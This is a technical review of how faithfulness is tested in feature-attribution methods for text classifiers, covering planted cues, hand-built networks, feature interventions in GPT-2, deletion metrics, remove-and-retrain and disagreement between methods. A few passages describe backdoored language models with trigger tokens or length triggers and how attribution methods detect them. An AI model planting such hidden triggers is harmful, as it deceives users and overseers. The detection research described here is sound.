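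To measure the cue's effect, researchers swapped names in about 10,000 test reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the bad actor's name. On negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the good actor's name. When 1% of the training reviews contained a cue name, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading name. The swaps give direct evidence that the classifier relied on the names, which is better than inferring reliance from high accuracy.

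Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether attribution scores distinguish the bad actor's name from a random one in 1,000 positive reviews. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen cue name gets a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral name, with 0.5 as chance. LIME and a new method, Head-based Token Attribution, both did better than Integrated Gradients over a range of cue frequencies. The new method multiplies the attention a token receives from a head by how much the token's vector would move the label through that head, then sums the results over the most influential heads. It had an advantage because the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same names.

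The comparison used absolute scores, so it couldn't show whether a method correctly marked the bad actor as evidence against a positive label. It also compared names across reviews, and a name can score unusually high for a name without being the top-ranked word in its review. Left-to-right models create another difficulty because they can't interpret a rating such as "4/10" until they have read both numbers, so the new method gave "10" a higher score than "4". Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a full stop could likewise rank first because the model had gathered the meaning of the sentence there.

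There is less evidence for models with billions of parameters. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters are misled by planted words, styles and concepts, but it computed SHAP values only for BERT and a classifier designed to resist shortcuts. In 100 restaurant and business reviews, the planted words got large positive values for the class they indicated and large negative values for the opposite class. As they should, these values shrank when the link between word and label was weaker in the training data.

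*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) put the cue in the prompt instead, using example texts that linked a trigger word such as "water" to a label. Masking words one at a time showed that the trigger had a strong influence. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), Integrated Gradients concentrated weight on the trigger "cf", which the attackers had trained a language model to associate with one class. These results are encouraging, but each comes from a single method, so they don't show whether the L2 norm would still beat the alternatives on a current model. There is no strong reason to expect that it would, given how differently it performed on BERT and the LSTM.

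### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, object that planting cues in data doesn't determine what a network learns from them. They trained an image classifier on two pictures, one for each class. Each had a large object in the center and a smaller one near the edge, and either object was enough to identify the class. The network reached 100% accuracy on the full pictures and on the edge objects alone, but only 50%, which is chance, on the central objects alone. A test that counted both objects as the right answer would have given a lower score to an attribution map that ignored the center, even though that map would have been faithful to the network.

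The objection applies to cues with several parts, since a network may need only some of the parts, but it doesn't apply directly to one-token cues, because those texts contain no second cue for the network to use.

Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, and it identifies the most common color among several colored patches. The first layers detect exact color values and the later ones count pixels, so the logit for each color equals the number of pixels of that color. In an image with 50 red and 30 blue pixels, every red pixel supports "red" and every blue pixel counts against it, because the softmax compares the two logits. The designers therefore know which pixels influence the prediction and whether each one supports or opposes it.

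Each method received an F1 score, which combined the share of its total weight that fell on relevant pixels (precision) with how strongly it marked those pixels (recall). The pass mark was 0.5. DeepSHAP, a form of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values, passed when signs were ignored. It failed when positive weights had to fall on supporting pixels and when negative weights had to fall on opposing ones. In places, it gave opposite signs to neighboring pixels of similar color, although all pixels of the same color have the same effect in this network. DeepSHAP therefore works well here for finding the relevant regions, but not for ranking pixels by signed weight.

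Other methods' results depended on their settings. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was the image's actual background color, a very dark gray (20 in each color channel), but failed when it was pure black, a common default. LIME's result depended on the program that divided the image into regions, which suggests that how one groups words could matter just as much for text.

A hand-built network can also be used to check the tests that rank attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues gave the network an erratic response to colors it wasn't designed for, to imitate a trained network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. One popular test inserts pixels in order of importance and measures the output. The correlation between this test's ranking of the attribution methods and the true ranking was 0.42 without the erratic response and 0.02 with it. For a test that deletes pixels, the correlation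 fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

Zhang and colleagues use their network only to reject methods, since a method that passes may still fail elsewhere. Even a failure should be interpreted with some caution, because the network responds only to exact color values, which is probably more abrupt than how most trained networks behave, and the experiments didn't include transformers. *Tracr* (2023) offers a way to extend the approach to text by compiling short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer. Such a transformer is fully understood, but the compiler will probably never produce a complete language model.

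### Intervening on features inside a language model

Another way to obtain a right answer is to change something inside a trained model and measure the effect. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. These directions are the features, and many of them respond to something people can recognize.

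Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the model's seventh layer. They recorded the features at the last token of film-review sentences and trained two probes, small classifiers that predict the sentiment from those features. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer of 32 units. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to assign each feature a weight for the probe's output.

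To measure a feature's actual effect, they set it to zero (ablation) or increased it (steering) inside GPT-2. They then recorded how much the logit of "wonderful" as the next word changed relative to that of "awful". With the nonlinear probe, the three methods' rankings of 116 features by magnitude had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. Their correlations with the effects of steering were much lower:

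| Weights | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe, its coefficients | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Nonlinear probe, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Nonlinear probe, Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Nonlinear probe, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The asterisks mark correlations that were significant after a correction for multiple tests. None of these stayed significant when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the analysis with ten random samples of 20 features. They conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness, and that finding the important features does not guarantee getting their direction right.

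The first conclusion seems sound, but the low correlations don't necessarily mean the methods are flawed. The weights explain the probe, whereas the interventions change GPT-2's choice of next word. For the linear probe, all three methods give exactly the same weights, which are the features' true contributions to its output. Their weak correlation with steering must therefore have another cause, such as the difference between what the probe uses and what GPT-2 uses.

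The failure on direction has a more mundane explanation. The weights in the table are signed averages over 2,000 sentences, and for the linear probe they equal

coefficient × (average activation in the 2,000 sentences − average activation in 100 background sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same dataset, so the difference between the averages is mostly sampling error and its sign is nearly arbitrary. The size of the error still reflects the size of the coefficient and how much the feature varies, which could be why importance could still be predicted. The coefficients, which aren't multiplied by this error, predicted direction best.

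SHAP's weights for individual sentences seem to indicate the direction of a feature's effect better than its averaged weights do, but their correlations with it are still weak. Among features active in a sentence, the weights for that sentence had an average correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effects of ablation for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one. For the averaged weights, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.44.

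Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to make pairs with a known difference. In one set of pairs, they appended a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence without sentiment words. In the other, they deleted the only sentiment word. They then tested whether SHAP gave higher weights to the features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones. The AUROC was 0.79 for insertions and 0.52 for deletions, barely better than chance. The deletions did affect GPT-2's output, since its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs, compared with 70% for insertions.

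Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. This makes some sense, because a ranking of the words in a text can't include a word that is no longer there. But the two edits also differ in position. The inserted word is always at the end of the sentence, next to the token whose features the study examines, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere. Inserting words in the middle of sentences would show how much of the gap is due to position.

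GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and the edits involve only single sentiment words. The results may not hold for larger models or for tasks in which the label depends on how several sentences relate to each other.

### Texts stitched together from several classes

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested explanation methods on hybrid documents, which require no invented tokens and no access to the model's internals. They shuffled the sentences of many documents, joined them in groups of ten and classified the results. If a network labels a hybrid as a post about electronics, the top-ranked word should come from an electronics post, and the explanation method scores a hit if it does. The test doesn't rely on annotators, who can overlook what a network has learned. For instance,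 the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts. A network would probably learn to use it, but an annotator didn't mark it as relevant.

The test covered five recurrent and convolutional networks on each of two datasets:

| Method | Business reviews, 2 classes | Newsgroup posts, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 |
| Gradient, L2 norm (four versions) | 0.57–0.77 | 0.21–0.82 |
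| LRP | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.85–0.94 | 0.78–0.89 |
| LIMSSE, explaining the logit | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 |

LIMSSE is a variant of LIME that runs the classifier on extracts of up to six words instead of deleting words at random. The random score for reviews is above one half, presumably because the network tends to predict the class that most of the sentences came from.

The L2 norm, which identified planted cues in BERT almost perfectly, was often no better here than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a sign. A hybrid review contains strong evidence for both classes, so an unsigned score may rank the strongest opposing word first. In the planted-cue test, the sign is hardly needed because the strongest evidence nearly always supports the predicted label. The two tests also used different networks, but the contrast suggests that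 the L2 norm is better for finding one dominant cue than for explaining predictions on texts with mixed evidence.

A different method did best in Poerner and colleagues' second test, which used networks trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. In English, this depends on the subject. LRP ranked the subject first in 86% to 91% of correctly predicted cases. LIMSSE, the best method for stitched reviews, did so in only 62% to 67%, no better than always choosing the word just before the verb. It did poorly because its short extracts often separate the subject from the verb.

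Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, score all the weights instead of only the top word. They adapt the image mosaics of *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases with Mosaics* (2021) by joining an equal number of sentences from the target class and from other classes, with a separator token between them. They use only sentences that the classifier labels correctly on their own. Positive weights should then fall on the target sentences and negative weights on the others:

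score = (support in target sentences + opposition in other sentences) / total magnitude

Dividing each sentence's weights by its length first keeps long sentences from dominating the score. Suppose that afterward the target sentence has 0.4 of support and 0.1 of opposition, while the other sentence has 0.1 of support and 0.3 of opposition. The score is (0.4 + 0.3)/0.9, or about 0.78. Random weights would score about 0.5.

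Mariotti and colleagues compared six methods on DistilBERT classifiers and found Integrated Gradients the best overall when they also took computing time into account. This is compatible with its poor results with planted cues, because they tried several special tokens as baselines, increased the number of steps until the completeness error was below 1%, and scored how weights divide between sentences rather than which token comes first. Their version of the plain gradient averaged the gradient values for each token to keep a sign. DistilBERT normalizes its embeddings as BERT does, so that version probably ranked mostly rounding error, and its results are weak evidence about gradients in general.

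The score also penalizes correct explanations of mixed sentences. The Shapley weights for "not bad, fun" are 1.5, −0.5 and 2. If this is a target sentence, the −0.5 for "bad" counts as an error, so the sentence alone would score 3.5/4, or 0.88. Leave-one-out gives all three words positive weights and would score 1, even though those weights add up to twice the logit. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that positive reviews may contain negative passages, and advise using such scores to compare methods rather than as absolute measures of accuracy.

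### How far artificial cues stand for real reasons

Planted tokens are a good model of some real defects. Toxicity classifiers have learned to react to words that name an identity group, and classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another have learned to react to negation. A developer who suspects such a defect can plant a similar cue in a copy of the training data and see which attribution method finds it. Bastings and colleagues recommend choosing a method for a particular hypothesis this way. Sarpong and Commey point out that planting a cue tests what the model relies on, which a comparison with words marked by annotators can't do.

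A planted cue determines the label by itself, so a method passes the test by ranking one or two tokens at the top. Most predictions have more complicated causes. In an ordinary review, a dozen words may each change the logit slightly, some in opposite directions. A precision of 0.99 on planted cues doesn't show whether the fifth word in such a ranking matters more than the tenth, or whether a weight of 0.4 represents twice the influence of 0.2.

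Real cues are also less reliable than planted ones. Eshuijs and colleagues found that an actor's name changed GPT-2's predictions even when it matched the expected label only 80% of the time, with accuracy on reviews containing a misleading name falling by four points. A cue this weak is harder to find because it changes few predictions, and the rest of the review contributes to them too. Their comparison of attribution methods used names that always matched the label, so it doesn't show how well the methods would detect weaker cues.

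Some influential features don't correspond to any particular word. *MetaBackdoor* also trained a model to switch to a particular class whenever the input exceeded a certain length. Integrated Gradients gave higher weights to the tokens around and after the point where the text passed that length, but no single token stood out, and the highly ranked tokens were ordinary words from the end of a news report. The paper treated this pattern only as a hint, then altered the inputs in controlled ways to find out which aspect of length the model was using.

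## Tests that delete or keep the top-ranked words

For an ordinary classifier and text, nobody knows the right ranking in advance. Most researchers therefore test a ranking by deleting the top-ranked words, or all the others, and measuring how much the prediction changes. Many papers that propose an attribution method report such a test, probably because it requires only a classifier and a ranking.

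### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

The two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words alone)

where p is the probability of the class that the classifier predicts for the full text. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction collapses without its top words. It has low sufficiency, because those words alone almost restore the prediction.

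Both values depend on how many words count as "top", so researchers usually average over several cutoffs. On a graph of the probability against the share of words deleted, the average drop corresponds to the area between the original probability and the curve, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Researchers can delete words from the top of the ranking (most-relevant-first) or from the bottom (least-relevant-first). Deleting from the bottom leaves the top words, so it is the sufficiency test with progressively fewer words kept.

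The toy classifier gives "not bad, fun" a probability of 0.95. Shapley values rank its words "fun", "not", "bad", while leave-one-out ranks them "not", "fun", "bad":

| Drop in probability | Shapley order | Leave-one-out order |
|---|---|---|
| Top word deleted | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Top two deleted | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| All three deleted | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Average (higher is better)** | **0.50** | **0.58** |
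| Only top word kept | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Top two kept | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All three kept | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (lower is better)** | **0.05** | **0.17** |

For a single text and a classifier we understand completely, leave-one-out does best on the test that deletes the top-ranked words, and Shapley values do best on the test that keeps only those words. Deleting "not" damages the prediction more than deleting any other word, but keeping "not" by itself is useless.

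### What each test favors by construction

If a deletion test uses the same output and the same replacement for missing words as leave-one-out, no other method can do better on the first deletion, because leave-one-out's top word is by definition the one whose removal lowers the output most. A sufficiency test similarly favors methods that score each word by what it adds to an empty text. Shapley values average a word's effect over removal from the full text, addition to an empty text, and all the cases in between, so neither test matches exactly what they measure.

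Value Zeroing blanks one token's internal vector at a time and measures the effect. Huang and Chan acknowledge that this gives it an advantage in deletion tests scored by probability, where they expect it to be the upper bound. Strictly, that holds only for the first deletion, because words interact. To weaken the advantage, they count how often the predicted label changes. A method can also search directly for the order of deletions that changes the prediction most. Cai and colleagues cite work showing that such orders get excellent scores without describing how the model reached its prediction.

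The usual tests also concentrate on words that support the prediction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) reports a rare test of negative weights. The researchers trained an ensemble of 50 decision trees to score the sentiment of airline tweets from −1 to 1, using 1,686 word features. In each of 2,928 test tweets, they took the feature with the most negative weight and replaced its value with the one from a random training tweet. If the feature had lowered the score, this change should raise it. The total rise was largest when SHAP assigned the weights.

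The baselines were weak because three of the four rank features for the whole dataset, so each had to use the same word, such as "thank" or "to", for every tweet. The comparison left out leave-one-out, which would have had the advantage here. A negative weight also didn't always mean evidence against the predicted label, because in an angry tweet the words with negative weights support that label. Still, the experiment tested whether the bottom of a signed ranking contains influential features, which ordinary deletion tests rarely do.

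### Recent scores on text classifiers

Han and colleagues tested Contrast-CAT on BERT classifiers for Amazon and Yelp reviews, IMDb film reviews and SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the tokens and computed the area under the curve of the drop in probability. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Method | Most relevant first (higher is better) | Least relevant first (lower is better) |
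|---|---|---|
| Contrast-CAT | 0.696 | 0.075 |
| Contrast-CAT without its deletion filter | 0.556 | not reported |
| TIS | 0.534 | 0.143 |
| AttCAT | 0.526 | 0.116 |
| TransAtt | 0.456 | 0.107 |
| Raw attention | 0.389 | 0.158 |

TIS masks groups of tokens and records the effect, AttCAT combines activations with gradients and attention, and TransAtt is a form of relevance propagation. The comparison included eleven other methods but not Integrated Gradients, SHAP or LIME.

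The second row shows how much the filter described earlier, which selects rankings by a deletion test, contributes to Contrast-CAT's score. Without it, the lead over TIS shrinks from 0.16 to 0.02. A stricter filter raised the score on every dataset. The least-relevant-first results are better evidence for the method because the filter doesn't select for them directly. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, however, Contrast-CAT's lead was large when the most relevant tokens were deleted first (0.63 against 0.36 for AttCAT) and small when the least relevant were deleted first (0.19 against 0.23 for raw attention, where lower is better).

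Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, trained a network to produce attributions directly. It first imitates explanations from existing methods that have passed a filter based on ten faithfulness metrics. Training then shifts to a second goal, which is to make the summed weights of random groups of tokens correlate with the drop in output when those tokens disappear. Four of the ten metrics measure such a correlation. Guo and colleagues then used all ten to compare DeepFaith with eight other methods on an LSTM and a transformer, for IMDb reviews and for AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. The table gives each method's average rank out of nine:

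| Method | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, transformer | AG News, LSTM | AG News, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Gradient SHAP | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

Occlusion, another name for leave-one-out, tied with DeepFaith overall on both news classifiers. It beat DeepFaith on plain deletion for both, with an average drop of 0.79 against 0.66 on the transformer. That is a good result for such a simple method, although most of the ten metrics suit it because they delete or insert tokens.

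LIME's poor ranks are weak evidence against it, because Guo and colleagues gave LIME and KernelSHAP only ten altered copies per text, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. Ten copies can't determine the weights of 200 tokens, so the two methods' word rankings were probably close to random. Yet on IMDb they had the best scores on an insertion test, which adds words to an empty text in ranked order, and the worst on the deletion test. The insertion test is hard to trust if rankings that are probably near random score best on it.

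*DeepFaith* also proves that one set of weights can be optimal on all ten metrics at once, assuming that some set puts every possible deletion in the right order. No set does this for the toy classifier. Deleting "bad" and "fun" lowers the logit more than deleting "fun" alone, so "bad" would need a positive weight. But deleting "not" and "bad" lowers it less than deleting "not" alone, so "bad" would also need a negative weight.

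Huang and Chan turned to larger language models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. The models had to answer with a label for IMDb, SST-2 and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In one experiment, tokens were removed or restored in steps of 5%, and the score was the average share of predictions that differed from the original:

| Test | Best on Llama | Best on Mistral |
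|---|---|---|
| Deletion (higher is better) | Value Zeroing, 0.286 (random 0.231) | Raw attention, 0.302 (random 0.238) |
| Insertion (lower is better) | DeepLIFT, 0.142 (random 0.213) | Plain gradient, 0.140 (random 0.224) |

A different attribution method scored best in each of the four combinations of two tests and two models. On IMDb, Integrated Gradients with only 16 steps did worse than random scores when tokens were deleted but better than random when they were inserted.

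The three studies could hardly have agreed on a winner, since each found its own new method best on its main measure and none tested the new methods from the other two. The older methods they share also rank inconsistently. Raw attention was mediocre on Han and colleagues' BERT classifiers but best at deletion on Mistral. Some of this variation must come from the different models, which is another reason not to apply one classifier's ranking of methods to another.

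### Texts unlike any the classifier has seen

Keeping only the top 1% of words in a 300-word review leaves three words. The classifier never learned to handle such a text, so its output may reflect the unfamiliar input more than the missing evidence. Deletion has the same problem once many words are gone. In the hand-built image network described earlier, an erratic response to unfamiliar inputs alone removed almost all the agreement between an insertion test and the true ranking of methods.

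**Soft masking.** Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, remove parts of each token's embedding instead of whole tokens. Their soft sufficiency test keeps each number in token i's embedding with probability a_i, the token's attribution score. A BERT token with a score of 0.9 keeps about 691 of its 768 numbers, and one with a score of 0.1 keeps about 77. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 1 − a_i. Both tests use the whole ranking and the size of the scores, so they need no cutoff. Because the scores must lie between 0 and 1, signed weights need rescaling first.

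To evaluate the measures themselves, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each one preferred a real method's explanation to random scores. They used BERT and two related models on four datasets, with five attribution methods:

| Measure | Hard version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft masking clearly helped, but random guessing would score 0.5. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since the formulas set every rise in probability to zero, and two explanations that both score zero are tied. The check also assumes that real methods are more faithful than random scores, which isn't always true. Soft masking makes the changes to the input less abrupt, but the input is still unnatural because an embedding with half its numbers missing doesn't represent a word any more than a gap does.

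**Controlling how much text is kept.** Huang and Chan found that soft masking introduced a bias of its own in a version of the measures adapted to language models. A method that gives high scores throughout keeps more of the text. On IMDb reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, Grad-ELLM kept 62, most gradient methods kept about 20, and Value Zeroing kept 8. Soft sufficiency, where higher is better in this version, followed almost the same order. Grad-ELLM got 0.138, random scores got 0.132, the second highest, and Value Zeroing got 0.032.

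Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their mean equals a target π and every method keeps the same expected share of the text. With scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, half of the text is kept on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the share to 36%. The final score is the area under the curve as π runs from 0.05 to 0.95. The power preserves the ranking but changes the proportions between scores, so the test doesn't use the exact weights the method returned.

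With this control, random scores fell to last place on soft sufficiency, as they should, and no method ranked first on both models. Most methods beat random scores only when more than about half of the text remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put their top words in the wrong order.

Grad-ELLM had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead is fragile. On one model it averaged 0.919 over five datasets, against 0.887 for DeepLIFT. It scored 2.398 on BoolQ and between 0.3 and 0.8 on each of the other four. If BoolQ were left out, Value Zeroing, raw attention and DeepLIFT would all rank ahead of it. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines by trying several options on the same measures. On the other model, random scores had the highest soft comprehensiveness on SST-2.

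**Normalized scores.** A value as high as 2.398 is possible because these measures divide the effect of the masking by the effect of blanking the entire text. This is meant to make scores comparable between classifiers, since a confident classifier's probability can drop further. In the toy example, blanking everything lowers the probability by 0.45 and deleting "fun" lowers it by 0.22, so the normalized comprehensiveness of "fun" is 0.49. Deleting "not" and "fun" leaves only "bad" and lowers the probability by 0.83, which gives 1.84. Normalization adds another unfamiliar input, the blank text, to the calculation, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs still applies. If blanking the text happens to change a model's probability only slightly, every score for that model becomes large.

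A language model can replace a top-ranked word while keeping the text fluent, but the test then measures the effect of the new word as well as the loss of the old one. Replacing "dreadful" with "superb", for example, will move the prediction further than leaving a gap would. Cai and colleagues object that generative models take away precise control over what changes. The test can also be circular, as noted earlier for input marginalization, where BERT supplied the replacements for both the method and its test.

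If the training data include copies of texts with random words masked, masked texts are no longer unfamiliar to the classifier. This works well for developers who can train the classifier they will deploy, but an auditor who retrains an existing classifier this way would be testing explanations of a different model. The match between training and test is also imperfect, because the test masks the most informative words rather than random ones.

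### Remove and retrain

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", adapts the model to exactly the gaps that the test creates. Hooker and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for image classifiers:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Delete the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 90%.
3. Train a new network on the edited images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

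The new network was trained on images with deleted pixels, so low accuracy should mean that the information is gone. Many popular methods did no better than deleting pixels at random. Cai and colleagues repeated the test with the plain gradient, a smoothed gradient and Integrated Gradients on three image datasets, and all three did worse than random deletion on every dataset.

A faithful ranking can fail ROAR, which deletes the top-ranked features and trains a new classifier, when the original classifier uses only part of the information in the data. Suppose film reviews contain both a star rating and words of praise, and a classifier uses only the rating. A faithful ranking puts the rating first. After the rating is deleted, a new classifier learns to use the words of praise and stays accurate, so the faithful ranking fails. ROAR therefore tests whether a ranking finds all the information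 about the label, including information that the original classifier did not use.

A second problem is that ROAR deletes the features with the highest signed weights and leaves those with large negative weights in place. Cai and colleagues prove that these remaining features can become more informative than before. Their theorem concerns a feature that occurs in two classes but is stronger evidence for one of them. The feature has a positive weight in examples of that class, so ROAR deletes it there, but it has a negative weight in examples of the other class and stays. After the deletion, the feature occurs only in the other class and therefore identifies it.

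Suppose 1,000 news articles are split equally among ten classes, and "court" appears in 60 law articles and 20 sports articles. An article containing "court" then has a 25% chance of being about sports. If the explanations target the probability, "court" can have a negative weight in the sports articles even when it raises the sports logit. In that case, ROAR deletes "court" from the 60 law articles but leaves it in the 20 sports articles, so every article that still contains the word is about sports. The information "court" provides about whether an article is about sports rises from 0.012 to 0.069 bits.

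The proof uses an approximation, and the information doesn't always increase for common words in a two-class problem. For example, if "court" appears in 300 of 500 law articles and 100 of 500 sports articles, the information falls slightly, from 0.125 to 0.108 bits. But the word still reveals the label wherever it survives, which is enough to distort the test.

### Keeping the top features instead

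One remedy is to delete by magnitude, which removes strong evidence of either sign. It doesn't help with informative features that the original network never used. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping only the top-ranked features and retraining on those. High accuracy is now the good result, and unused information no longer counts against a ranking. The table compares Integrated Gradients with a random ranking, in percent accuracy:

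| Test | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photos (CIFAR10) | Larger photos (STL10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% deleted, network retrained (lower is better) | 97.0 vs 78.6 | 79.5 vs 63.3 | 60.7 vs 60.2 |
| Top 10% kept, network retrained (higher is better) | 99.0 vs 78.6 | 83.9 vs 63.3 | 72.0 vs 60.2 |
| Top 10% kept, output layer retrained (higher is better) | 96.5 vs 32.9 | 31.6 vs 19.1 | 36.3 vs 15.3 |

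The first column shows that negative weights can leak a lot of information about the label. A network trained on the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked lowest was almost as accurate as one trained on the top 10%.

The last row shows a version that freezes the original network and retrains only its output layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also stays closer to the model under study, because the frozen layers can't learn to use features they didn't already use.

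Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top features and concluded that this hardly distinguished between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones, which made ROAR look more discriminating than it is. That seems fair, but they weaken their own case by judging the tests partly on whether Integrated Gradients comes first, as they expect from theory. The same results therefore can't serve as independent evidence for Integrated Gradients.

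Keeping features can leak the label too. For example, a method could always rank "the" first in positive reviews and "a" first in negative ones, even if the classifier ignores articles. A new classifier trained on the top-ranked words would be perfectly accurate, although the ranking would be unfaithful. Another reason to retrain only the output layer is that it makes this kind of leak harder to exploit.

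Cai and colleagues used the version that needs less computation, along with its counterpart that deletes by magnitude, on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. On ResNet50, a convolutional network, methods with an explicit baseline generally did best. On SwinT, a transformer, Integrated Gradients did no better than random. It failed both tests and often gave high weights to uninformative parts of the image. It scored about the same as gradient times input, as it had with a zero baseline on BERT in the planted-cue experiments.

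These retraining results come from images, and the accuracies won't transfer to text, where 10% of a short review may be two words. The argument about signs should transfer, because it depends only on features that several classes share. "Great" occurs in negative reviews too, as in "a great cast wasted". ROAR would delete it from the positive reviews, where it has a positive weight, and leave it in many of the negative ones, so the retrained classifier would learn that "great" signals a bad film. The test that needs less compute could be adapted to BERT by keeping the top-ranked words, freezing the 12 layers and retraining only the output layer.

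## Agreement between methods and stability of rankings

Deletion tests rarely identify one best method, so analysts often run several on the same prediction and trust whatever the results have in common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, all of whom used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Twenty-one considered a different set of top features to be disagreement, 19 a difference in sign, and 18 a different order. Almost all (24) thought the weights themselves can't be compared across methods, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

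### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Four of them take the k features with the largest magnitudes from each of two explanations and calculate what share of the k features meets a condition:

- Feature agreement: the feature is on both lists.
- Rank agreement: it is on both lists, in the same position.
- Sign agreement: it is on both lists, with the same sign.
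- Signed-rank agreement: it is on both lists, with the same position and sign.

For "not bad, fun", leave-one-out gives weights of 3 for "not", 2 for "fun" and 1 for "bad", while the Shapley values are 1.5, 2 and −0.5.

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Signed-rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

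With k = 2, both lists contain "not" and "fun", but in opposite orders. With k = 3, feature agreement must be 1 because the text has only three words. "Bad" ranks third on both lists, but with different signs. The same two explanations can therefore agree completely or not at all, depending on the measure and k.

Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts AG News articles by topic. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank and signed-rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher for some pairs, such as the plain gradient and gradient times input, which scored 0.61.

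For comparison, two random rankings of a 44-word text would have an average feature agreement of 0.25 and an average rank agreement of 0.02. Rank agreement is also very strict. If two methods order the words identically except that one puts an extra word first, every other word moves down one place and rank agreement is 0, even though the two top-11 lists share 10 words. Correlations over whole rankings suggest milder disagreement, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

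Attribution methods show similar disagreement on newer classifiers. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares five methods on a more recent relative of BERT. It measures the agreement between two methods with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens on both methods' lists by the number on either. SHAP and LIME had the highest average, 0.31, which for lists of equal length means that they shared just under half of their tokens. In one correctly classified abstract, no token appeared on all five lists.

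In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition, a criterion that selects for plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreement in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

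### Different definitions and noise

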